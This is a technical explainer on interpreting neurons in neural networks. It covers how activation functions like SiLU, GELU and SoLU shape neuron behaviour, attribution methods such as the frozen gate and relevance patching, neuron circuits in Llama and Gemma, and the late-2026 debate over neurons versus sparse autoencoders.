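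A layer as a whole can classify well even when its neurons' exact magnitudes are ignored, for a statistical reason. If each of d neurons slightly favours the right class on average, their combined support grows in proportion to d. If the errors from ignoring exact magnitudes are mostly independent, they grow only in proportion to √d. Making the layer four times as wide therefore doubles the ratio of support to error. This gives no reason to think that an individual neuron's magnitude is meaningless.

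### One function, different balances

The same networks show how one-sided SiLU neurons are in practice. Let m₊ be the average size of a neuron's positive outputs and m₋ that of its negative ones. Göring and colleagues measure the imbalance as

(m₊ − m₋) / (m₊ + m₋)

This is 1 for a ReLU neuron that is sometimes active. For their tanh networks it was almost exactly 0. For SiLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, the average over the last hidden layer depended strongly on the network's width:

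| Neurons per layer | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

A value of 0.94 means that a neuron's positive outputs are on average 32 times as large as its negative ones, while 0.37 means they are only about twice as large. So networks with the same activation function, trained on the same images, can have neurons that behave almost like ReLU neurons or neurons with substantial negative outputs. Positive and negative outputs were usually more balanced in wider networks. This balance has to be measured in each model because the activation function alone doesn't determine it.

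Even so, Göring and colleagues treat positive activations as more important than negative ones. In another experiment, they penalised networks during training when images of the same class activated the same neurons. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU, they penalised shared positive neurons rather than shared signs, because positive neurons contribute most of the output. A SiLU network trained this way still classified 97% of its training images correctly, but its accuracy on new images fell from roughly 80% to 40%. The penalty may have changed other things, but the result fits Kong and colleagues' finding that removing positive values does more harm than removing negative ones.

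These experiments don't show whether the same is true of language models, as Göring and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier choosing among ten or a hundred classes can lose a lot of information and still choose correctly, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and small changes in those probabilities raise its loss. Flipping negative outputs severely damages language models too, but the equivalent test would be to randomise the magnitudes, keep the signs and measure the loss.

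The experiments include no gated layers. Göring and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between positive and negative outputs may explain why designers favour SiLU, GELU and gated layers. In a gated layer, this explanation could apply only to the gate's output, because multiplying it by the linear value produces large activations of either sign.

### Modular addition

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can work out the algorithm a network has learned and check whether it changes with the activation function. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons to add two numbers modulo 97. Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The networks used ReLU, GELU, SiLU, tanh or a quadratic function, with three random starting points for each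 function.

Each neuron's pre-activation is the sum of one weight that depends on the first number, a, another that depends on the second number, b, and a constant. In most neurons, the weights for a rise and fall as a regular wave. The weights for b and the output weights follow waves of the same frequency. A wave's phase describes how far along it is shifted, and with every function except tanh the phases obey a simple rule:

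φ_out = φ_a + φ_b

The rule makes the neurons favour the right answer. For a neuron with frequency ν, let A = 2πνa/97 − φ_a and B = 2πνb/97 − φ_b. If the waves are cosines, the pre-activation is cos A + cos B. Under the phase rule, the output weight for a possible answer c is cos(A + B + Δ), where Δ = 2πν(c − a − b)/97. Swaroop shows that with ReLU and random phases, the neuron's average contribution to the score of c is

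(4 / 3π²) · cos Δ

or about 0.135 · cos Δ. For the right answer, Δ is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all the contributions add up. For a wrong answer they mostly cancel.

| Function | Neurons with clear waves | Correlation between φ_out and φ_a + φ_b | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 233 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GELU | 228 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SiLU | 242 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
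| Quadratic | 151 | 0.940 | 0.996 |
| tanh | 251 | 0.048 | 0.996 |

The quadratic figure also exceeds 0.999 once Swaroop leaves out dead neurons. An interpretation worked out for a ReLU network would therefore carry over to GELU and SiLU with the same phase rule. This is expected because the linear part that the three functions share contributes nothing to the average above, which leaves only their even parts. These differ in size, but all of them are larger when cos A and cos B have the same sign.

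The shape of the waves in the input weights depends on the activation function. ReLU produces nearly square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, and the other functions don't. Swaroop built ReLU networks by hand and found that square input waves gave slightly better accuracy than cosines, 98.5% against 97.9% with 256 neurons. With a quadratic function, cosines did better. So someone who described neurons by the exact pattern of their weights would find differences even when the algorithm is the same.

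### Why tanh looks different

In the tanh networks, φ_out equals either φ_a + φ_b or that sum plus π (half a turn). Ignoring these half-turn shifts raises the correlation from 0.048 to 0.967. Swaroop concludes that tanh networks learn a somewhat different algorithm and leaves studying it to later work.

Part of the difference is only a convention. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a neuron's input weights, constant and output weights doesn't change what it computes. The reversal shifts all three phases by π, so φ_out changes by π and φ_a + φ_b changes by 2π, which has no effect. A neuron that follows the first version of the rule is therefore equivalent to one that follows the second. Gated neurons have a similar ambiguity when w_in and w_out both change sign.

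Some of the difference is probably real, because a tanh neuron needs a constant or an equivalent offset in its weights. Without one, adding half a turn to both A and B flips the sign of the neuron's output but leaves cos(A + B + Δ) the same, so its average contribution is zero for every answer.

This also affects how to interpret another of Swaroop's tests, in which he rebuilt each network from its frequencies and phases, using ideal waves and no constants. The rebuilt ReLU, GELU, SiLU and quadratic networks were at least 99.5% accurate, while the rebuilt tanh network was 0.8% accurate, about the same as guessing. But a tanh network built this way would fail even with perfect phases.

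Success in this test doesn't prove that a readable pattern in the weights determines the output, even in a network with a single hidden layer. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, a trained ReLU network got only 0.4% of new sums right, but the network rebuilt from its weights got 95.8% right. The weights contained the phases of a correct algorithm that the trained network wasn't carrying out successfully.

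### Gated layers and structure across neurons

Swaroop's networks have no gates, but *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) compares plain and gated MLP layers in one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 113. The plain layer had 512 neurons and the gated layer had 340, so they had nearly the same number of parameters.

Fourier concentration measures how closely each neuron's activation follows a single wave as the sum a + b changes. It is the share of the variation that falls at the strongest frequency, so a neuron that follows one pure wave scores 1. The measure was also applied to the layer's leading principal component, the direction along which its activations vary most. The table gives averages over five random starting points and includes mixture-of-experts layers with one active MLP per token.

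| Layer | Single neurons | Leading component |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Gated | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of experts, plain | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of experts, gated | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Individual neurons in the gated layers look much less structured than those in the plain layer, but the gated layers' leading components follow a wave at least about as well as the plain layer's. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that gating rotates the structure out of individual neurons and into directions that combine many of them. The gated layer scored 0.17 and 0.48 with SiLU in the gate instead of GELU, so the choice between these two functions doesn't explain the difference from the plain layer.

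Multiplying the gate values by the linear values seems to cause the drop in score. In one gated network, the gate values scored 0.36 and the linear values 0.37, but their product scored only 0.22. The smaller number of neurons in gated layers doesn't explain the drop. On a different addition task, a plain layer still scored about 0.45 after its neurons were halved, while a gated layer with the same reduced number of neurons scored 0.07.

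The averages are less reliable than they appear in the table, because scores varied a lot between starting points and one plain network scored only 0.09. One of the paper's figure captions gives nearly 100% accuracy for every type of layer, but a later table gives an average of 66.8% for the plain layer with GELU, so some of those networks had not learned the task. Including them probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, since the four plain networks other than the one that scored 0.09 averaged about 0.40.

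A low score also doesn't mean that a neuron is random. A neuron that responded equally to six frequencies would score 0.17, but a researcher could still describe it completely. Scaling up a gated neuron's w_in and scaling down its w_out by the same factor makes its activation larger without changing its output, so one neuron could dominate the leading component because of this scaling alone. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would discourage such imbalances here, but analysing what each neuron adds to the residual stream would be safer.

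The effect may also depend on the task. When the networks had to count how often each token occurred, 93% of gated neurons were highly selective for particular tokens, compared with 33% of plain ones. Smithline and Mascioli measured this selectivity at the layer's first set of weights, before a gated neuron's gate and linear values are multiplied. Both results are compatible with the idea that these two values can be easier to interpret than their product. This supports recording them separately, as GLUScope does, and checking combinations of neurons before concluding that a layer has no structure.

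### Gates that cannot grow large

Reading top-activating examples assumes that a neuron's largest values matter most. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tested whether a gated language model needs large positive gate outputs at all. The study replaced SiLU in the gate with a function called MemGLU:

c · tanh(g) / cosh(g)

Here g is the gate value and c is a fixed scale. The output peaks at c/2 when g is about 0.88, then falls towards zero. The researchers set c so that the gate's output had the same typical size as SiLU's at the start of training, which limited the peak to 0.30 in the smaller model and 0.35 in the larger one.

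They trained models with 9 million and 30 million parameters on 50 million and 500 million tokens. At each size they trained three pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same starting weights and were trained on the same text in the same order. The table shows average loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Model size | SiLU gate | MemGLU gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
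| 9 million | 5.727 | 5.720 | −0.11% |
| 30 million | 3.554 | 3.558 | +0.12% |

MemGLU was better in all three pairs at the smaller size and worse in all three at the larger size. Both gaps are tiny, and because the direction changed with size, they don't predict what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

The researchers also altered the finished SiLU models, without retraining, wherever the gate value was above 0.88. SiLU's output at that point is 0.62.

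| Change above 0.88 | Added loss, 9 million | Added loss, 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the output at 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Fade the output towards zero | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Set the output to zero | 0.403 | 0.960 |

In the larger model, setting these outputs to zero multiplied perplexity by about 2.6. Even holding them at 0.62 added 28 times as much loss as training with MemGLU from the start, although MemGLU's peak is lower. Removing values from a trained model can therefore make them seem much more important to language modelling than they are. The same may be true of negative gate outputs, since Shazeer's model with a ReLU gate, which has none, did almost as well as his model with a SiLU gate.

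For SiLU gates, the measurements partly support the habit of looking at high values. In the 30-million-parameter models, the 5% of gate values above 0.88 accounted for 55% of the total squared activation. Even in these models, though, looking only at those values would miss the other 45%.

With MemGLU, gate values above 0.88 were nearly as common (4%) but accounted for only 9% of the squared activation. Listing the texts with the highest gate values would be misleading in such a model, because a gate value of 4 produces only about 7% of the peak output.

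In MemGLU, positive and negative gate values also have the same effect, apart from the sign of the result. Flipping the signs of both w_gate and w_out would leave the neuron's contribution unchanged, so even the sign of the gate value is a convention. A small language model can evidently predict text almost as well when its activation function doesn't favor one sign of the gate value. The study didn't examine whether MemGLU neurons are easy to interpret.

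### A function designed for readable neurons

In an older experiment, *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic changed the activation function specifically to make neurons easier to interpret. GELU multiplies a neuron's pre-activation, z, by a factor that depends only on z. Their function, SoLU, replaces that factor with a softmax, which gives each neuron a share of a fixed total according to how its pre-activation compares with the others in the layer. Pre-activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). SoLU therefore preserves a strong response in one neuron but shrinks a pattern spread thinly over many.

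On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. With a normalisation step added after SoLU to rescale the layer's outputs, models with up to 50 billion parameters closely matched the performance of ordinary models of the same size.

Elhage and colleagues then compared how easy the neurons were to interpret. At each of five model sizes, they took 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model. They mixed the neurons so that the judges, who were members of the research team, didn't know which model each one came from. For each neuron, the judges looked at about 20 passages on which it was highly active and had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

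In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the baseline models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, which had 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU models, so SoLU doesn't account for all of the improvement.

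"Softmax Linear Units" also raises the concern that SoLU might hide some features while making others clearer. If SoLU shrinks a pattern spread over many neurons, the normalisation step can enlarge it again before it reaches the output weights. The judges saw the values before normalisation, so they would have missed this.

One of the researchers checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is consistent with the model still using patterns that SoLU had made hard to see.

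Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. Top examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active, and the researchers no longer consider this a good guide for designing models whose neurons have single meanings. The problem is worse when the design itself favors clear strong activations, as SoLU does. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that an activation function can change what interpreters see in top examples, but weak evidence that the whole layer became easier to understand.

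### From small networks to large ones

Small networks are most useful for disproving general claims. If gated neurons in a small network can look disorganised while their layer follows a clear pattern, then unreadable neurons alone don't prove that a layer is unreadable in any model. And if a small language model can predict text without large gate outputs, then the task doesn't inherently require them, although larger models might still benefit from them.

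These experiments are much less useful for estimating how common or how strong an effect is in large models. Several effects changed with model size even within these experiments. SiLU's imbalance depended on width, the small difference between MemGLU and SiLU reversed, and SoLU's advantage shrank in the largest model. The tasks matter too, because modular addition has a short exact solution that repeats across frequencies, while ordinary text requires a model to combine many partly reliable patterns.

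A more direct test would use matched language models of a realistic size, like the 1.3-billion-parameter models that Mirzadeh and colleagues trained from scratch with different activation functions. Adding a gated version and a blinded comparison of neurons would show how much the function itself matters. The judges would need to see examples from the whole range of activations to avoid SoLU's problem. For gated neurons, they would also need to see each sign combination separately.

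## Choosing neurons and directions by their effect on the output

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so explaining a particular output requires a way to pick out the few that produced it. The most direct method is activation patching, which replaces a component's value with its value on another prompt, reruns the model, and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution methods take much less computation because they estimate all the contributions from one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. The simplest estimate multiplies a value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. This estimate is exact across a ReLU neuron, but it can have the wrong sign across a GELU or SiLU neuron with a negative pre-activation.

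### Why gradients mislead below zero

For a ReLU neuron, the pre-activation z times the slope equals the neuron's output, because the slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. This isn't true for SiLU. At z = −3, its output is −0.142 and its slope is about −0.088, so the product gives an estimate of −3 × −0.088 = +0.264.

| z | SiLU output | Slope | z times slope | Frozen gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
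| −4 | −0.072 | −0.053 | +0.211 | −0.072 |
| −3 | −0.142 | −0.088 | +0.264 | −0.142 |
| −1.278 | −0.278 | 0 | 0 | −0.278 |
| −0.5 | −0.189 | 0.260 | −0.130 | −0.189 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.731 |

The estimate has the wrong sign wherever z is below −1.278, because SiLU slopes downwards there. At −1.278 the slope is zero, so the neuron gets no credit for its most negative output. GELU has the same problem below −0.752. For example, at z = −1 its output is −0.159, but the estimate is +0.083.

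The gradient correctly describes small changes, such as the fall in SiLU's output when z rises from −3 to −2.9. But a neuron's contribution is the difference between its actual output and zero, which is a much larger change.

The errors mostly affect neurons in earlier layers. When a score multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient, the gradient is taken after the neuron's own activation function, so it passes back only through the activation functions of later layers. The "again" neuron in OLMo is in the last layer, so its score isn't affected. The score of a neuron near the start of the network depends on many thousands of later neurons, and any of them with a strongly negative pre-activation can pass back credit with the wrong sign.

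### Freezing the gate

The frozen gate, in the table's last column, is a simple fix. It treats σ(z) in SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) as a constant in the backward pass. This leaves the forward pass unchanged and makes the estimate equal to the neuron's output, z · σ(z). The same rule works for GELU, with Φ(z) in place of σ(z).

The price is that the frozen gate ignores how the gate itself would respond to a change in z:

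| Change in z | Actual change in SiLU | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the frozen gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −3 to −2 | −0.096 | −0.088 | +0.047 |
| From −3 to 0 | +0.142 | −0.264 | +0.142 |

When a neuron's input is below the point where the activation reaches its minimum, the frozen gate gives the wrong sign for the effect of a small change, and the gradient is nearly right. So the frozen gate is better for dividing up an output the model has already produced, and the gradient is better for predicting the effect of a small change. Freezing the gate also gives no separate credit to whatever opened or closed it, which is often what an interpreter most wants to know.

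Integrated gradients, an older fix, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value. For SiLU with a baseline of zero, multiplying the exact average by z also gives the neuron's output, and the average accounts for how the gate changes along the path. In practice, researchers approximate the average with a limited number of steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. Ten evenly spaced steps from zero to −3, using the slope at the end of each step, give −0.058, which has the right sign but is less than half the size of the exact value, −0.142.

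### Sharing credit in a gated layer

A gated layer also multiplies a gate output by a linear value to produce each activation. Multiplying each factor by its own gradient counts the full product twice, so the half rule assigns half of the product to each factor. The table shows both methods for a SwiGLU neuron with a linear value of 10.

| Gate value | Activation | Gradient, credit to gate | Gradient, credit to linear value | Frozen gate and half rule, credit to each |
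|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.42 | +2.64 | −1.42 | −0.71 |
| −1.278 | −2.78 | 0 | −2.78 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 28.58 | 32.64 | 28.58 | 14.29 |

In the first row, the gradient's two credits add up to +1.22, but the activation is −1.42. In the second row, the credits add up to the activation, but the gate's credit is zero.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prove that the half rule preserves total credit through each gated layer. With the gate frozen at s, the activation is s · (w_gate · x) · (w_in · x), so doubling x makes it four times as large. For any function with this property, x times the gradient is exactly twice the function's value. Without the half rule, credit would therefore double at every gated layer during the backward pass, and a path through ten such layers would get about a thousand times too much. The equal split is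 a convention, though. A neuron's gate and linear values would share the credit equally even if only the linear value varied across tokens.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) propose softening the gate as well as freezing it. Their backward gate is σ(z/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the gate less steep. With softening, the credit no longer matches the output exactly: at z = −3 and τ = 2, it would be −0.547, almost four times the real value. They soften only ReLU and max-pooling, and keep τ at 1 for SiLU and GELU, which is just the frozen gate. They do this because the argument for softening assumes that a layer's pre-activations vary independently around a given input, which is less plausible in networks with attention and layer normalisation. Softening is meant to keep features visible when they fall just short of the threshold.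 At the setting they use, a ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of −0.3 passes back 31% as much credit as a fully active one, instead of none.

In image classifiers, replacing gradients with these rules improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened them in seven and had an unclear effect in seven. The gains were less consistent in the one transformer tested, where the gates were not softened. Results there improved in 13 of 20 comparisons and got worse in five. Satkiewicz and colleagues didn't test language models.

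### Checking attribution against real interventions

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested the frozen gate in language models. Its method, relevance patching (RelP), combines the frozen gate with the half rule and with similar rules that hold attention weights and normalisation factors constant. The test used sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". For 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped, the researchers compared the scores from RelP and from ordinary gradients with the results of activation patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients.

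This improvement can't all be attributed to freezing the gate, because RelP changes several rules at once. Earlier work attributed the failure of gradients in the residual stream largely to normalisation, which RelP also freezes. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

RelP isn't always better than ordinary gradients. Arora and colleagues tested it on a benchmark for identifying which attention heads and whole MLP layers of Llama 3.1 matter for a task. RelP and an ordinary gradient method both had an average error of 0.08, while two versions of integrated gradients had average errors of 0.10 and 0.16. RelP's advantage may therefore depend on the size of the units, and the relevant results here are those for single neurons.

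### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuit of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence templates, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural, then tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 new pairs. They counted a neuron separately at each token position.

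Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. The first test is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model, C is the model with every neuron outside the circuit held at its average, and ∅ is the model with all neurons at their averages. Completeness uses the same formula, but holds the circuit at its average and leaves everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because removing it leaves none of the behaviour.

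Circuit size depended heavily on what the researchers counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used MLP outputs, the coordinates of the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used MLP activations, the numbers that multiply the output weights, and found circuits about 100 times smaller than with MLP outputs. This fits the privileged-basis argument, since the activation function acts on the activations, not the output coordinates. It also agrees with the finding in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) that MLP activations in GPT-2 medium represented simple linguistic concepts better than the other internal values tested.

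With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In Gemma 2, a family of models that use GEGLU, circuits built from activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs. They also came close to SAE feature circuits, even when the SAEs were four times as wide.

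An older result seemed to show the opposite. In the smallest Pythia model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. If those neurons were coordinates of MLP outputs, as Arora and colleagues say was usual in earlier work, the choice of unit probably explains much of the difference.

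Some neurons in the agreement circuits matter through their negative activations. One neuron in layer 19 had the highest score at the subject noun in one of the templates. It activates negatively on English plural subjects, such as "they", and positively on a less consistent set of Spanish and Portuguese verb forms. The automatic description of its negative activations covers only references to objects or concepts, so Arora and colleagues had to read the examples to see the connection with grammar.

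Agreement is a favourable test because each template has a single two-way contrast. Even a small circuit can be hard to follow. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 of them among the top 1,000 neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

In a second test, Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, using the separate descriptions for positive and negative activations that Choi and colleagues had written. The 23 neurons fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work with transcoders had found the same six groups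 in a different model.

Of the 23 neurons, 13 were in the circuit because of their negative activations. This is close to half, as expected if the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention. Descriptions of only the positive side would have been wrong for most of this circuit.

Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the output changed as expected from the group's description. It did for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. One neuron in the "say a capital" group, which acts through negative activations, had a large effect by itself. Scaling it between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried.

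These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do roughly what their descriptions predict, but weaker evidence that the account is complete. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, after excluding 12 others from their circuits, and used whichever multiplier between −4 and 4 best suited each group. The threshold also kept only neurons that raised the scores of the model's top answers, so it left out any that lowered them.

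### Groups of neurons that recur

Both of these tests began with a behaviour that the researchers had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from ten million ordinary prompts instead:

1. For each prompt, multiply every neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. Ignore the sign, and keep the five highest scores in each layer.
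2. Link neurons that appear together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide this network of links into groups, called communities, of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test each community on ten million new prompts.

A community had to pass three tests within the same set of layers. Zeroing the community's neurons and zeroing nearly all the neurons in those layers each had to change the prediction substantially. Keeping the community while zeroing the rest had to leave the prediction almost unchanged. In the last two tests, a few neurons that were important on over 20% of prompts were never zeroed.

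At least one community passed on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with about 3% for communities whose neurons had been shuffled. On 3.3% of prompts, one community passed across at least 12 layers. A community that passes explains only what the layers where it passes contribute to the prediction, so the method partly explains the prediction on about one prompt in ten.

The clearest example is a set of six neurons in six layers that make the next word start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured how much the predictions changed on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, these six plus four that are always on, gave 0.053.

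The six neurons are also partly redundant. With the rest of their layers still zeroed, removing any one of them hardly changed the prediction, although one of them alone could produce most of the group's effect. Testing neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. Other communities depend on a single neuron. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing that neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

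Shilov and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the neurons in step 1, using a smaller set of prompts:

| How neurons were ranked | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Size of activation | 2.72% |
| Size of activation times length of w_out | 2.74% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Choosing neurons by the size of their activations did no better than using shuffled communities. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the shuffled communities contain neurons that the gradient method had already picked. It is still the strongest evidence against using large activations to find the neurons behind a particular prediction. Multiplying each activation by the length of w_out, which corrects for the arbitrary scale of a gated neuron's activation, made almost no difference, so scaling isn't the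 main problem.

The method is limited because it examines only the last token, assigns each neuron to just one group per division, and uses ordinary gradients, which have errors below zero. It ignores the sign of each score, so it can select neurons with negative activations, but the communities don't record which sign mattered. Repeating the search with a frozen gate would show how many communities it misses because of gradient errors.

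### The case for learned directions

Roughly nine prompts in ten remain unexplained, and one possible reason is that many computations don't belong to small sets of neurons. With superposition, no choice of neurons can give every feature its own unit. A sparse autoencoder can, because its designers decide how many features it has. It calculates a list of coefficients from a vector x,

c = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b₁) + b₂)

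and then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few non-zero coefficients.

Because the coefficients in this design can't be negative, each feature can be read like a ReLU unit. A coefficient of zero adds nothing, and a higher coefficient always adds more of the same direction. A gated neuron that writes "east" when its activation is positive and "west" when it is negative can become two features, each with its own list of top examples. Transcoders usually have non-negative coefficients too.

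This restores the meaning of the sign, but it doesn't explain how the original layer works or remove the problem of weaker activations, which also affects neurons in ReLU networks. When a negative gate value produces a direction, an SAE can represent the result, but its coefficients don't show that a negative gate was involved. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly distinguishes descriptions that predict when a feature is active from explanations that identify computations the model uses.

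Critics also point out that a dictionary only approximates the model's activations, and the part it fails to reconstruct can matter. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the reconstruction errors of residual-stream SAEs from their agreement circuits, performance collapsed, though removing the errors for MLP and attention layers did less harm. Features can also split, so that one concept is spread over several, or absorb each other, so that a general feature stays off wherever a more specific one is on. Neurons have no reconstruction error because the model itself computes with them.

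In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that the two approaches overlap. Across 13 open transcoders, they looked for features whose reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features accounted for over half of all feature activations and most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model. They also reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder. The remaining features varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting points.

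This is good evidence that a large part of what transcoders learn was already present in individual neurons. The other features may still be meaningful, since there may be several equally good ways to divide up what individual neurons don't capture. The overlap was largest in late layers, where neurons tend to affect specific words.

### The debate over neurons in late 2026

Several researchers have argued that learned dictionaries should no longer be the default. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, and that researchers can understand most neurons directly. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token, they kept only the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096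 neurons in the chosen experts, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

The poor results for large activations in the community study don't contradict this, because the two tests measure different things. Large activations account for most of what a layer adds to the residual stream, but they are a poor guide to which five neurons per layer determine a particular word. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, in which the gate value and the linear value are both negative. This suggests that keeping only the strongest activations removes something necessary for reasoning, and that part of it comes from negative gate values, which ReLU would set to zero.

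The sparsity figure doesn't carry over to all models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one token in a larger model would therefore involve many more neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that such results depend on the prompts, even though one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in untested situations.

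In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can therefore respond to many unrelated texts and still have a clear role in any one of them, which weakens the argument from polysemanticity. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

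Practical tests moderately support using neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Comparing the ways to make a shortlist

| Way of choosing | What it favours | What it misses |
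|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | Neurons with rare, strong positive values | The negative side, and whether the output matters |
| Shape of the distribution | Neurons with irregular pre-activations, such as Wasserstein neurons | Where zero lies, and what the neuron writes |
| Weight geometry | Neurons that write along or against what they read | How often each sign combination occurs |
| Attribution | Neurons that contributed to a particular output | Behaviour on other prompts, and contributions that never change |

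Attribution is the best starting point for explaining a given output, partly because it doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale and sign of a gated neuron's weights. Multiplying w_in by a nonzero constant and dividing w_out by it multiplies the activation and divides the gradient by that same constant, so their product, the attribution, stays the same.

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated settings, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its gate value is positive only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output weights. Its positive activations all come from a negative gate value and a negative linear value, which usually makes them weak. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Attribution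 can find such a neuron, but explaining it still requires looking at the right combination of gate and linear signs and at the output weights.

The other methods are still useful for choosing neurons before there is a particular output to explain. Weight geometry covers every neuron without running the model, and Kong and colleagues used the shape of the distribution to find a small set of neurons whose negative values the model clearly depends on. Neither method is enough to show what those neurons do on a given prompt.

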